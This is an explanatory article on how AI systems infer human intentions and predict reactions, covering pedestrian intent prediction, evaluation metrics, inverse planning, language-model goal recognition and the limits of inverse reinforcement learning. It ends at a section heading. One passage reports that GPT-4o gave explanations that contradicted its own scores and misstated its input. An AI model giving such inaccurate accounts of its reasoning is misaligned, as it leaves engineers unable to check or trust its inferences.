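# How AI systems infer human intentions and predict human reactions, and how reliable the predictions are

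## What it means to infer an intention and to predict a reaction

Intention recognition means using a person's behaviour, speech or circumstances to infer what they are trying to do. Reaction modelling means predicting how a person will respond to an event, a message or something the machine does. Driverless cars, robots, voice assistants and chatbots depend on one or both, and researchers now also use language models as stand-ins for human audiences. Nobody can check either output when the machine produces it, because an intention is a state of mind and the reaction has not happened yet.

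Suppose a woman is standing at a kerb as a driverless car approaches, and the car's software must decide whether to slow down. The problem has four steps. First, the software observes where she stands, how fast she moves and which way her head points. Second, it infers an intention from these observations, such as that she means to cross. Third, it predicts her next act, such as that she will step out within two seconds. Fourth, it predicts how she will respond when she sees the car brake or hold its speed. Engineers often merge several of these steps in one model, but each step can succeed while the next one fails.

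Software may track a pedestrian's movements accurately and still infer the wrong intention. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the example of a woman at a bus stop who puts one foot in the road, perhaps only to look for the bus. It shows that software that follows only her path could register a crossing she never intended. The opposite error is more dangerous. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) warns that someone who intends to cross may stand still, or walk alongside the street while checking the traffic, and a path-based method may then rate that person as no collision threat. Better tracking would not fix either error, because the software would still be missing the information that the first pedestrian is at a bus stop and the second is checking the traffic.

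Suppose a system correctly infers that a pedestrian intends to cross the road to reach a shop. That intention alone doesn't determine whether she will step out now, in a minute, or fifty metres further along. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, point out that such an intention persists through most changes in traffic. She may wait for a gap or walk to a signalled crossing, but she will still intend to cross for as long as she wants to visit the shop.

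An encounter can also go wrong when the software correctly predicts her next act. Suppose it predicts that she will pause at the edge of the road, and she does. The car stops to let her cross, but she keeps waiting, and neither of them moves. *Cooperative Decision-Making in Shared Spaces* (2023) describes this deadlock and proposes a solution. A camera system estimates the strength of her intention to cross from gestures, posture and eye contact, and the software multiplies the safe distance it keeps from her by that estimate. If she shows little sign of crossing, the distance shrinks, and after a certain time the car carefully drives on. This solution depends heavily on the inferred intention, so if the system misreads her posture, the car would leave less room around her when she is about to walk.

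A pedestrian's reaction is hard to predict partly because she is also trying to predict what the car will do. With a human driver, she could look for eye contact or a wave of the hand, but *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) notes that a fully autonomous vehicle removes that confirmation. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) suggests that pedestrians hesitate in front of a car that holds a smooth, steady speed because it may look to them as if it will not yield. Her reaction also depends on how such cars have behaved before. If they always yield, pedestrians can learn to assert priority every time, and the cars stop making progress. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) discusses this as the "Freezing Robot Problem".

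These distinctions already affect how driverless cars treat pedestrians. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, summarised a test by Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, who stepped onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and waited. Waymo's driverless taxis often failed to stop for him. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo said that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, along with the speed and proximity of other vehicles. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anybody in a crosswalk. He presumably intended to cross if the car stopped, but he stood still after one step and so did not show the forward motion that the software uses as a signal of intent. A car that always stopped for people in crosswalks would have needed only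 to detect that he was in one, without inferring his intention.

### Desire, goal, intention and reaction

A desire is a wish for something, whether or not the person plans to act on it. A goal is the outcome that a person's actions aim at, such as reaching the other side of the road. An intention, unlike a desire, is a commitment to a course of action, though the person might not carry it out. A reaction is what a person does, says or comes to think in response to something. It may involve no prior intention, as when someone flinches at a car horn.

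The idea of intention as commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In his example, a person wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both. The person can have both desires without being irrational, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that this is because intentions are typically parts of plans, which people use to coordinate their own activities over time and with other people's activities, and a plan that nobody could carry out is no use for coordination.

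On this account, even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a person who has made that commitment tends to keep the intention without reconsidering it, and reasons from it about how to carry it out. This is why intentions are worth inferring. If roadworks close her usual crossing, a woman who intends to catch a train will look for another way across, while one who would merely like to catch it may turn back. But plans are also typically partial, and people fill them in as circumstances change. A pedestrian at the kerb may have decided to go to the shop but not where to cross, in which case software cannot infer her intended crossing point because she does not have one yet.

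Bratman also gives a reason to be cautious about inferring intentions from behaviour. He imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both, and he sensibly tries for both to improve his chances of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he has hit it intentionally. Yet he cannot rationally have intended to hit it, because he treats the two targets alike and so would also have had to intend to hit the second, knowing that he could not hit both. An onlooker who saw him steering skilfully towards both targets would naturally ascribe two intentions to him, and on Bratman's view both ascriptions would be mistaken.

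Not all philosophers accept this. Hugh McCann objects that Bratman multiplies intention-like states. An alternative view is that the player does intend both outcomes, and that other considerations can outweigh the demand for consistency among intentions. Donald Davidson came to treat intention as an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Some philosophers inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe deny that intending is a separate mental state and hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. Bratman's account is still the most useful for judging machines, because it distinguishes what a person wants, what she has settled on and what she does, and a machine can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others.

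Researchers who build the systems use the words more loosely. Rasouli and Kotseruba observe that papers on pedestrians use "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, and that with few exceptions both phrases mean predicting actions. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, do distinguish the two, defining crossing intention as the pedestrian's internal decision and crossing prediction as a forecast of her future presence on the road. In work on language, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Multimodal Intent Recognition*, define intent recognition as inferring a user's underlying goal from text, speech or other interaction data. In practice that often means choosing a label from a fixed list, such as the 77 labels in BANKING77, a collection of customer-service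 messages to banks. Such a label identifies the type of request but not how firmly the customer is committed to anything.

A video can show whether a pedestrian crossed, but not whether she intended to. To label intentions in PIE, a widely used set of annotated traffic videos, its creators showed clips to human viewers, asked whether the pedestrians in them wanted to cross, and averaged the answers. Rasouli and Kotseruba say that such labels are estimates, not ground truth. They chose not to use the intention labels in JAAD, another set of traffic videos, which are cruder because the annotators marked every bystander they considered irrelevant to the car as having no intention of crossing. Even with the better labels, a perfect score would show only that a machine agrees with onlookers, who may have misread the pedestrian.

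### Settings and history

The importance of each of the four steps varies by setting. On roads, all four matter and usually happen within seconds. A robot that moves among people forecasts where they will go to choose its own path. Software assistants such as Siri and Alexa infer from a command which service the user wants, and Zhao and colleagues describe similar uses in smart homes and driver-assistance systems. A chatbot may have only the person's words to go on, and people often leave much of what they want unsaid. Simulated audiences are unusual because they can be used to forecast a reaction without observing any behaviour or inferring any intention. Researchers give a language model a description of a person and treat its response to a question or an advertisement as a forecast of that person's response.

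Computer scientists began studying this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, calling it plan recognition. A typical program searched a library of plans for those consistent with the actions observed so far. Henry Kautz formalized this approach in logic, but his theory provided no way to rank the consistent explanations. If somebody fills a kettle, for example, the program could not determine whether tea or coffee was more likely. At about the same time, *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned Bratman's philosophical ideas into a formal specification for artificial agents, including the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Later researchers attached probabilities to the candidate explanations. One family of methods, inverse planning, looks for the goal that would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Work on language began with hand-written templates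 and keywords. It then moved to BERT, a model that learns from large amounts of text before it is trained for a particular task, and later to large language models, which can sort requests with few or no labelled examples.

### How predictions are scored

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. It means little unless compared with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer.

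Suppose a person reads 100 posts, likes 70 and dislikes 30. System A predicts "like" for every post, so it is 70% accurate without using any information about the posts. System B tries to distinguish the liked posts from the disliked ones. It correctly classifies 50 of the 70 liked posts and 18 of the 30 disliked posts, so it is 68% accurate. Compared with System A, it gets 20 fewer of the liked posts right and 18 more of the disliked ones.

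Yet B is the better choice for anyone who wants to know this person's taste. When B outputs "like", which it does 62 times, it is right 81% of the time, whereas the person likes 70% of posts overall. When it outputs "dislike", it is right 47% of the time, which is well above the 30% of posts that the person dislikes overall.

Balanced accuracy, which is the accuracy within each true class averaged over the classes, shows this. It is 50% for A (the average of 100% and 0%) and about 66% for B (the average of 71% and 60%). Always giving the same answer scores 50% on a two-way question and a third on a three-way question, however unequal the classes are in size. Rasouli and Kotseruba report balanced accuracy for pedestrians because the classes in their data differ greatly in size.

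The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the table of right and wrong answers. Write TP for the likes that the system gets right, TN for the dislikes it gets right, FP for the dislikes it takes for likes, and FN for the likes it takes for dislikes. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that carry no information. For B, the numerator is 50 × 18 − 12 × 20 = 660 and the denominator is about 2,224, so the MCC is about 0.30. A never outputs "dislike", so its formula divides zero by zero, and by convention the result counts as 0.

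Many systems give each case a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often report the AUC for these systems. AUC is the chance that the system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, here a liked post above a disliked one, and guessing gives 0.5. Papers on pedestrians also commonly report F1, which combines the share of the system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases that it finds. F1 needs care because its value depends on which class counts as positive.

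| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 68% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 66% |
| MCC | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUC (ties count half) | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| F1, with "like" as positive | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| F1, with "dislike" as positive | 0 | 0.53 |

When "like" is the positive class, F1 wrongly ranks the uninformative system first, as plain accuracy does. A high F1 on the more common class is therefore weak evidence by itself, and it helps when papers also report AUC and MCC, as Ashayer and colleagues do.

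None of these scores reflects how serious a mistake is, and failing to predict that a pedestrian will step out is far worse than braking for one who stays put. Rasouli and Kotseruba give more weight to predictions made well before the pedestrian acts, when a car can still use them. They also compute a strict consistency score, in which they count the software as wrong about a pedestrian if its answer changes even once from one half-second of video to the next.

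Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If a system puts the chance of crossing at 80% for each of a thousand pedestrians, about 800 of them should cross. A well-calibrated system may still be unable to tell people or posts apart. A system that gave every one of the 100 posts a 70% chance of a like would be perfectly calibrated for this reader, with an AUC of 0.5. A system can also rank cases well but state probabilities that are far too confident. Temperature scaling, a common correction that Ashayer and colleagues use, divides the system's raw score by a constant before converting it into a probability. With a constant of 2, a stated 90% becomes 75%. The order of the cases and the AUC stay the same, but a car whose software brakes whenever the chance of crossing exceeds 80% would no longer brake in this case.

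## Working backwards from actions to goals

To infer a person's intentions, software must calculate how probable each of the person's possible goals is. One well-studied method is inverse planning, which starts from the person's actions and infers the goals that would explain them. This reverses ordinary planning, in which a program starts from a goal and finds actions that would achieve it.

Suppose a household robot detects that a woman has got up from her chair. She may be going to the kitchen, where the robot could help her, or to the front door, where it would be in her way. The robot's software starts with these two candidate goals and gives each a prior probability, which is its probability before she takes a step. The priors could reflect her habits, but in this example they are equal. The software then calculates how likely her first step would be if she were going to the kitchen,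 and how likely it would be if she were going to the door. Following Bayes' rule, it multiplies each goal's prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the two products so that they add up to 1. After her next step, it repeats the calculation with the updated probabilities as the priors.

In symbols:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × ∏ P(a | s, g)

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Here g is a candidate goal, s is the person's situation, such as where she is standing, and a is the action she takes. P(g) is the prior probability of the goal, and P(g | actions) is its probability given her actions. P(a | s, g) is the probability that someone with goal g would take action a in situation s, and ∏ means that the software multiplies these probabilities together for all the actions so far. Q_g(s, a) is a score for how good the action is for someone pursuing g. In a house, it might be minus the length of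 the shortest route to the goal that begins with that step. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the software must rescale the results to add up to 1, across the goals in the first line and across the available actions in the second. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the model assumes that people choose the best action for their goal. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best action.

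Suppose the woman can step left or right. For someone going to the kitchen, the left step scores two units more than the right one, and for someone going to the door it scores two units less. With β = 1, a person bound for the kitchen is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to step left as right, so the probability of a left step is 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a person bound for the door. If the woman steps left, the kitchen's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and after a second left step it is 0.98. With β = 0.1 the ratio is only exp(0.2), or about 1.2, and the same two steps raise the kitchen's probability to 0.55 and then to 0.60. The results differ only because of β, which the engineers chose in advance.

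### A wrong β and a missing goal

If the engineers set β too high, the software will give one goal a higher probability than the evidence justifies. Suppose they set β to 1, but the woman often wanders, as β = 0.1 describes. On about half of her trips, her first two steps will go the same way. The software will then give one of the two goals a probability of 98%, and that goal will be wrong about 40% of the time. It is still the better guess, but a robot that acts whenever a probability passes 95% would often act on the wrong goal. Setting β too low makes the software need more evidence than it should. If the woman behaves as β = 1 describes, software with β = 0.1 needs ten left steps in a row to reach the 88% that a single step justifies.

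The value of β also depends on the units of Q. If the engineers measure routes in half-metres instead of metres, every difference in Q between two steps doubles, and they must halve β to keep the predictions the same. They therefore can't reuse a value of β in a new task without checking it against behaviour in that task.

A goal missing from the list is a worse problem, because further observation cannot fix it. Suppose the woman is going to a cupboard next to the kitchen, and the cupboard is not on the list. Its prior is zero, and zero times any likelihood is still zero. Her steps look just like those of someone going to the kitchen, so after two of them the software gives the kitchen a probability of 98%. If the cupboard had been on the list, with the same prior as the other two goals, the kitchen's probability would have been 47% after one step and just under 50% after two, and it would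 never have passed 50%.

Listing every possible goal is rarely practical, since the software has to work out a plan for each one. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that instead proposes candidate goals as it observes. It was tested on Block Words, a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an onlooker tries to guess it. The blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words. When a tower reads "ink", the program uses statistics of English spelling to propose "pink", then tests that guess with inverse planning. If the player next puts the T block on top of the P block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to take the T off again to spell it.

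The program was about as accurate as an exact calculation over all the possible words, with a fraction of the computation. But it depends on a dictionary and would never propose a word from another language. No such dictionary exists for most human goals. A kitchen robot would need statistics about which small goals tend to go together, such as boiling water and making tea, and it would miss any goal those statistics don't cover.

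### Actors who make mistakes

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed inverse planning in 2009 as a theory of how people understand one another's actions. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains that such models assume the actor has worked out in advance how good every possible situation is. The actor's only errors are random slips in single actions, and the parameter β controls how often they happen. People also make mistakes in planning, such as locking themselves out because they didn't think about the keys.

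Alanqary and colleagues demonstrated this problem using a maze with three coloured gems, some of which may be behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one animation, the actor wants the red gem, which is behind two doors, but uses a key on the first door without collecting the two other keys and gets stuck at the second. The 18 people whose judgements the researchers analysed generally recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could tell that the actor would never reach the gem. At that moment, the older kind of model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, which was now the only gem the actor could reach without a key. The model assumes that someone who wants the red gem is very unlikely to put it out of reach, so it treats the mistake as evidence of a different goal.

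*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a method for such cases, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It assumes that the actor plans only a limited distance ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. The program keeps a collection of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan the actor might be following. After each new action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the action and drops some of those that don't. It extends a plan only when the actor has reached the end of it or has done something not in it. Under this method, the wasted key is evidence that the actor wants the red gem, because a short-sighted person heading for that gem would use it. Turning back, which the older models may treat as a random step, suggests that the actor has noticed a need for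 another key.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks against Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which here uses the formula above and calculates the value of every situation beforehand. For most of the tasks, that calculation was too large to finish properly, so they also ran a version that had the recorded paths in advance. Nobody could use that version live, but it is a demanding comparison. The table shows how often the top-ranked goal was the true one after a quarter, half and three-quarters of each path.

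| Task | Candidate goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Comparison with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53%, 56%, 67% | 42%, 44%, 86% |
| Maze with gems | 3 | 74%, 74%, 74% | 44%, 60%, 80% |
| Block Words | 5 | 78%, 84%, 91% | 73%, 80%, 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 65%, 87%, 87% | 94%, 100%, 100% |

The new method does better after a quarter of the path on three of the four tasks, and worse after three-quarters on all four. It treats an actor as committed to a plan, so a few actions can be strong evidence for one goal. It may also drop the true goal early, when that goal looks unlikely. An optional step can bring dropped goals back, but these figures come from runs without it, which may account for some of the difference.

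Many of the test paths came from simulated actors that planned just as the method assumes they do, which inflates its measured accuracy. When the simulated actors stopped planning sooner than the method assumed, its accuracy in the maze three-quarters of the way along fell from 73% to 53%. In Block Words, it fell from 87% to 43% when the actors used a much cruder rule of thumb to guide their search. On the recorded moves of five people, the method reached 79% in the maze and 73% in Block Words. Guessing would score 33% and 20%, so these results are encouraging, but five people is a very small sample.

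Alanqary and colleagues later added two more kinds of error, unintended actions and temporary confusion about the goal, as when somebody trying to spell "pear" spells "paer". How far someone gets before correcting a mistake can indicate what kind it is. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys has probably slipped, while someone who walks all the way to the bus stop first has failed to plan. But each kind of error that a model allows gives it another way to explain the same actions, and it's often impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a person made a mistake or wanted something else.

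### Planners, landmarks and language models

Engineers who work on plan recognition have usually wanted a method they can apply to a new task without building a new model of the actor. Ramírez and Geffner showed in 2009 and 2010 that an ordinary planning program could do most of the inference. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) explains that Ramírez and Geffner's approach solves two planning problems for each candidate goal to establish whether the observed actions fit an optimal plan for it. Buying flour, for example, fits a good plan for baking bread but is a detour for someone who only means to return a library book. The approach works for any task whose rules an engineer can write down, but planning problems can be extremely hard to solve, and each additional goal adds two more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the approach assumes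 the goal is always achievable, so it cannot interpret the actions of someone who has made their goal impossible to achieve.

Pereira and colleagues found a method that takes less computation. For each goal, their program looks in advance for landmarks, which are actions that every plan for reaching the goal must include. Anyone making tea has to heat water, for instance. The program then ranks the goals by the share of their landmarks that the actor has already completed. The method doesn't require a value for β, but it produces a score rather than a probability.

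Gusmão and colleagues compared this landmark-based method with four language models. They gave each model the rules of a task, the starting position, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a complete plan, and asked it to assign each goal a likelihood. The problems came from four standard planning tasks and had 14 or 15 candidate goals on average. An answer counted as correct if it ranked the true goal first, alone or tied with others. To correct for ties, precision divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals ranked first, so it equals the chance of finding the true goal by picking one of them at random.

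| Method | Actions observed | Correct | Goals returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 10% | 45% | 1.3 | 39% |
| Landmarks | 100% | 99% | 1.2 | 89% |
| GPT-OSS | 10% | 67% | 4.9 | 28% |
| GPT-OSS | 100% | 97% | 1.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 47% | 4.6 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 79% | 1.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 44% | 4.1 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 45% | 1.8 | 32% |

With a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS, a small model from OpenAI that anyone can download, returned almost five goals per problem. That helps explain why it seems to beat the landmark method by a wide margin, even though its precision was well below that method's. With all the actions, its precision was slightly higher than the landmark method's. GPT-4o was no more accurate when it saw ten times as much evidence, which suggests that it was mostly matching the list of goals to its general knowledge of such tasks.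 GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, improved with more evidence but still missed the goal in about a fifth of the problems where it had every action. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5, often produced no usable answer and got 25% right even with complete plans.

The test may understate what language models can do. The prompt required scores before any reasoning. It also did not mention that actions could be missing from the sequence, so some answers rejected incomplete sequences as impossible. Better prompts might fix both problems, but making the explanations trustworthy will be harder. GPT-4o in particular gave reasons that contradicted its own scores, and in one case it stated that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did, so an engineer could not check an inferred goal by reading its explanation.

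### How early a correct answer can come

In that comparison, the actions were selected at random from the whole plan, so even a sample of a tenth of them might include the last step. A robot or car that has to predict a person's goal has seen only the person's first actions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy under that harder condition. The researchers simulated people walking to one of 24 destinations, such as places to eat, study or exercise. Each simulated person had stable preferences and sometimes wrongly believed that a place was closed. The researchers trained several neural networks on 2,040 walks and tested how often each network's top prediction was the true destination.

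For people who appeared in the training data, the best network was right 14% of the time after a tenth of the walk, 36% at the halfway point, 53% after eight-tenths and 59% after nine-tenths. For new people, its accuracy rose from 12% to 60% over the same range. Random guessing would score 4%, but a more useful baseline is to guess the place the person has visited most often, which scored 12% for people in the training data and 15% for new people. After a tenth of the walk, the network barely beat that baseline for people in the training data and did worse than it for new people.

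The researchers also ran an inverse-planning program on the same walks. The program was based on the correct assumption that the walkers took nearly the shortest route, and the researchers tuned its β on similar walks.

| Share of the walk observed | Best neural network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 30% |
| 50% | 36% | 35% |
| 60% | 41% | 38% |
| 90% | 59% | 68% |
| 100% | 56% | 93% |

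The network's accuracy drops slightly at the end because it averages over all the points on the path, which dilutes the one that matters most. Inverse planning doesn't have this problem and is nearly always right by the end of the walk. Halfway along, however, it is wrong almost two times in three, even though its model of how the walkers move is nearly correct. A more sophisticated program is unlikely to do much better from the same observations, because they don't yet contain the information needed to identify the goal.

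If the kitchen and the front door lie along the same corridor, each step down the corridor is equally good for both goals, so the likelihoods in the formula cancel and the probabilities stay at their priors, whatever the value of β. The steps change the probabilities only once the routes separate. Early predictions therefore depend mostly on the information the software already has about the person. Doering and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of their network. Without the part that estimates a person's preferences from past walks, accuracy fell substantially, most of all early in the walk. Removing the part that estimates which places the person believes to be closed changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

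An engineer must therefore choose between early predictions and reliable ones. A system that calls a lift for someone walking through a building must act early enough for the lift to arrive first, but at that point it may be doing little more than guessing from the person's habits. If it waits until the person is almost at the lift, it will usually be right, but by then the person could press the button just as quickly. The choice is easier when there are few candidate goals and their routes separate early. In the maze, with three goals, and in Block Words, with five, Sequential Inverse Plan Search was right about three-quarters of the time after only a quarter of the path.

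### Matching onlookers and matching the truth

All the accuracy figures so far compare an inferred goal with the known true goal. Many studies of inverse planning instead test whether a model gives the same answers as people who watch the same actions. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. Their PHASE animations show two simple shapes moving around a room with walls, coloured corners and objects they can push. Each shape pursues a programmed goal, such as taking the blue object to the red corner or getting away from the other shape. There are 36 possible goals, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

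Two hundred people judged 100 of these animations, with 20 people per animation. On average, they picked the true goal 78% of the time. They also largely agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.92 between the answers of two random halves of the group. This agreement doesn't establish that they were right, but pooling their answers may help a great deal. In a separate experiment with 186 people, the most common answer matched the true goal for 97% of the PHASE animations. Those people had favourable conditions, since every shape had one fixed goal.

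Ying and colleagues also tested SIMPLE, an inverse-planning model that includes a physics simulator. It guesses the two shapes' goals, relationship and strength, simulates how they would then move, compares the result with the animation and revises its guesses. In three of the four kinds of scene, its accuracy on goals did not differ significantly from people's. In the fourth, where the shapes compete for the same object, SIMPLE scored 59% and people 76%, though there were so few of these scenes that the model's true figure could lie anywhere from 41% to 77%. In one of them, a green shape steals a blue object to take it to its own corner, and SIMPLE gave weight to the possibility that the green shape was only trying to obstruct the other shape. A version without the physics simulator got only 35% of goals right even in scenes where the shapes ignored each other. SIMPLE relies on the same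 kind of simulator that produced the animations, an advantage it would lose outside the laboratory.

SIMPLE's probabilities had a correlation of 0.82 with the distribution of people's answers, compared with less than 0.6 for every other model in the study. SIMPLE was also the most accurate, but the model that best matches people is not always the most accurate. In the maze with gems, Sequential Inverse Plan Search had a correlation of 0.89 with the judgements of eight people in a pilot study, while the comparison method's was 0.51. However, on a larger set of paths, the comparison method was more accurate after three-quarters of the path.

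Imitating people can even mean reproducing their errors. In the Block Words study with hundreds of possible words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed some rounds to begin with misleading moves. In one of these, people kept favouring words that the early moves had suggested, such as "atom" and "custom", and so did the program. An exact calculation over all the words should avoid that error. Across all the rounds, the version of the program that most resembled people tracked two candidate words at a time, though it matched people's answers only modestly better than the exact calculation did. The researchers had also chosen the program's settings to make its answers resemble people's. Alanqary and colleagues likewise chose their models' settings to maximise the correlation with human judgements. Their correlation of 0.87 is therefore good evidence about how people interpret mistakes, but it doesn't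 measure how often the model would identify a real person's goal.

The same caution applies to *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), which extends inverse planning from moving points to bodies with arms and legs. Its model accounts for gravity and the effort a movement takes, so it can represent a person who picks up one block to let the blocks resting on it fall into place. The paper reports that the model's answers were closer to people's than those of simpler models and of a leading vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text). Agreement with observers is the right test for the paper's purpose, which is to explain how human observers reason.

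Agreement with human observers would also be the right test for a robot whose designers want bystanders to interpret its movements correctly. But a driverless car needs to predict where a pedestrian is actually going, even if every onlooker would have guessed wrong. That is harder to test, because experimenters usually know the true goal only when they have assigned it themselves, either to a simulated actor or to a person playing a game. Nobody has assigned a goal to a pedestrian in a street, so the intention labels in PIE, the collection of traffic videos, had to come from viewers' judgements.

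## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Inverse planning starts with a list of possible goals, but such a list would leave out much of what people want. A woman cycling to work wants to arrive, but she may also want to avoid hills and traffic. To recommend routes to her, software needs an estimate of how much farther she would ride to avoid a hill. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, estimates such trade-offs from behaviour. It produces a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The method searches for one that the observed behaviour would maximise, or nearly maximise, over time.

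Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But a reward function can improve recommendations without being the one travellers actually have.

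Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every action scores zero, all routes are equally good, so whatever the cyclist does is optimal. Excluding that case still leaves many others. Some of the differences between them are harmless, because doubling every score, for example, doesn't change which route is better. But other differences matter. If the cyclist always takes a short, flat road through a park, her choice doesn't show whether she likes the park, dislikes hills or wants the shortest ride. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell acknowledged this ambiguity in the paper that introduced the method.

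Observing her in other conditions can help. If the park closes and she rides over a steep hill to save two minutes, she probably wasn't avoiding hills. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity. Their own method chooses the environment where another demonstration would be most informative, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. But they assume that the demonstrator acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, and their guarantee weakens in proportion to how far she falls short of that.

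### The planner and the reward

People often fall short, and not only at random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this creates a deeper ambiguity, which observing someone in more environments need not remove. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever leads from what she wants to what she does, including her biases and mistakes.
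2. An observer sees the behaviour, but neither the reward function nor the planner.
3. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would turn that reward function into that behaviour.
4. The behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.
5. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, and the true one is probably more complicated.
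6. An observer who wants to know the reward function must therefore assume something about it, or about the planner, that observation cannot supply.

Suppose a chess player moves her queen to a square where her nephew's knight can take it, and loses the game. She may have blundered, or she may have been letting him win. The table lists some explanations for her play, including some that nobody would believe.

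| What she is after | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| Winning | She plays sensibly but overlooks knights |
| Losing | She chooses as if she had the opposite aim |
| 1 point for each move she in fact makes, 0 for any other | She takes the move with the highest score |
| −1 point for each move she in fact makes, 0 for any other | She takes the move with the lowest score |
| Nothing, since every move scores 0 | She makes the same moves whatever the scores are |

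All five explanations produce the same moves. The first two do so because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. Let p(R) be the behaviour that planner p produces from reward function R. The reversed planner, −p, treats every reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). If the reversed planner is given the negative reward, the two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R).

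Under the second explanation, the player wants to lose but always acts against her own aim, so she would fight on in every position, just as a player who wanted to win would. Her failure to resign therefore doesn't rule this explanation out. Watching more games would not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

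### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. Any explanation of the chess player's moves must contain enough information to generate them, so none can be much shorter than a program that just generates the moves. Adding "she makes these moves regardless of what she wants" or "she wants to make exactly these moves" to that program makes it barely longer. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest.

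The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than others that fit the same behaviour, because it has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate model of how people choose would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product and person, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of purchases isn't enough to work out how much of a price came from bias rather than preference.

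Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples and call it a conjecture. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Despite these gaps, one damaging result doesn't depend on the conjecture. In any reasonable language, reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little to a program's length, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. A machine that chose the opposite would work against that person, which is one argument for machines that remain unsure of people's wishes and defer to them.

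### Predicting someone without knowing what she wants

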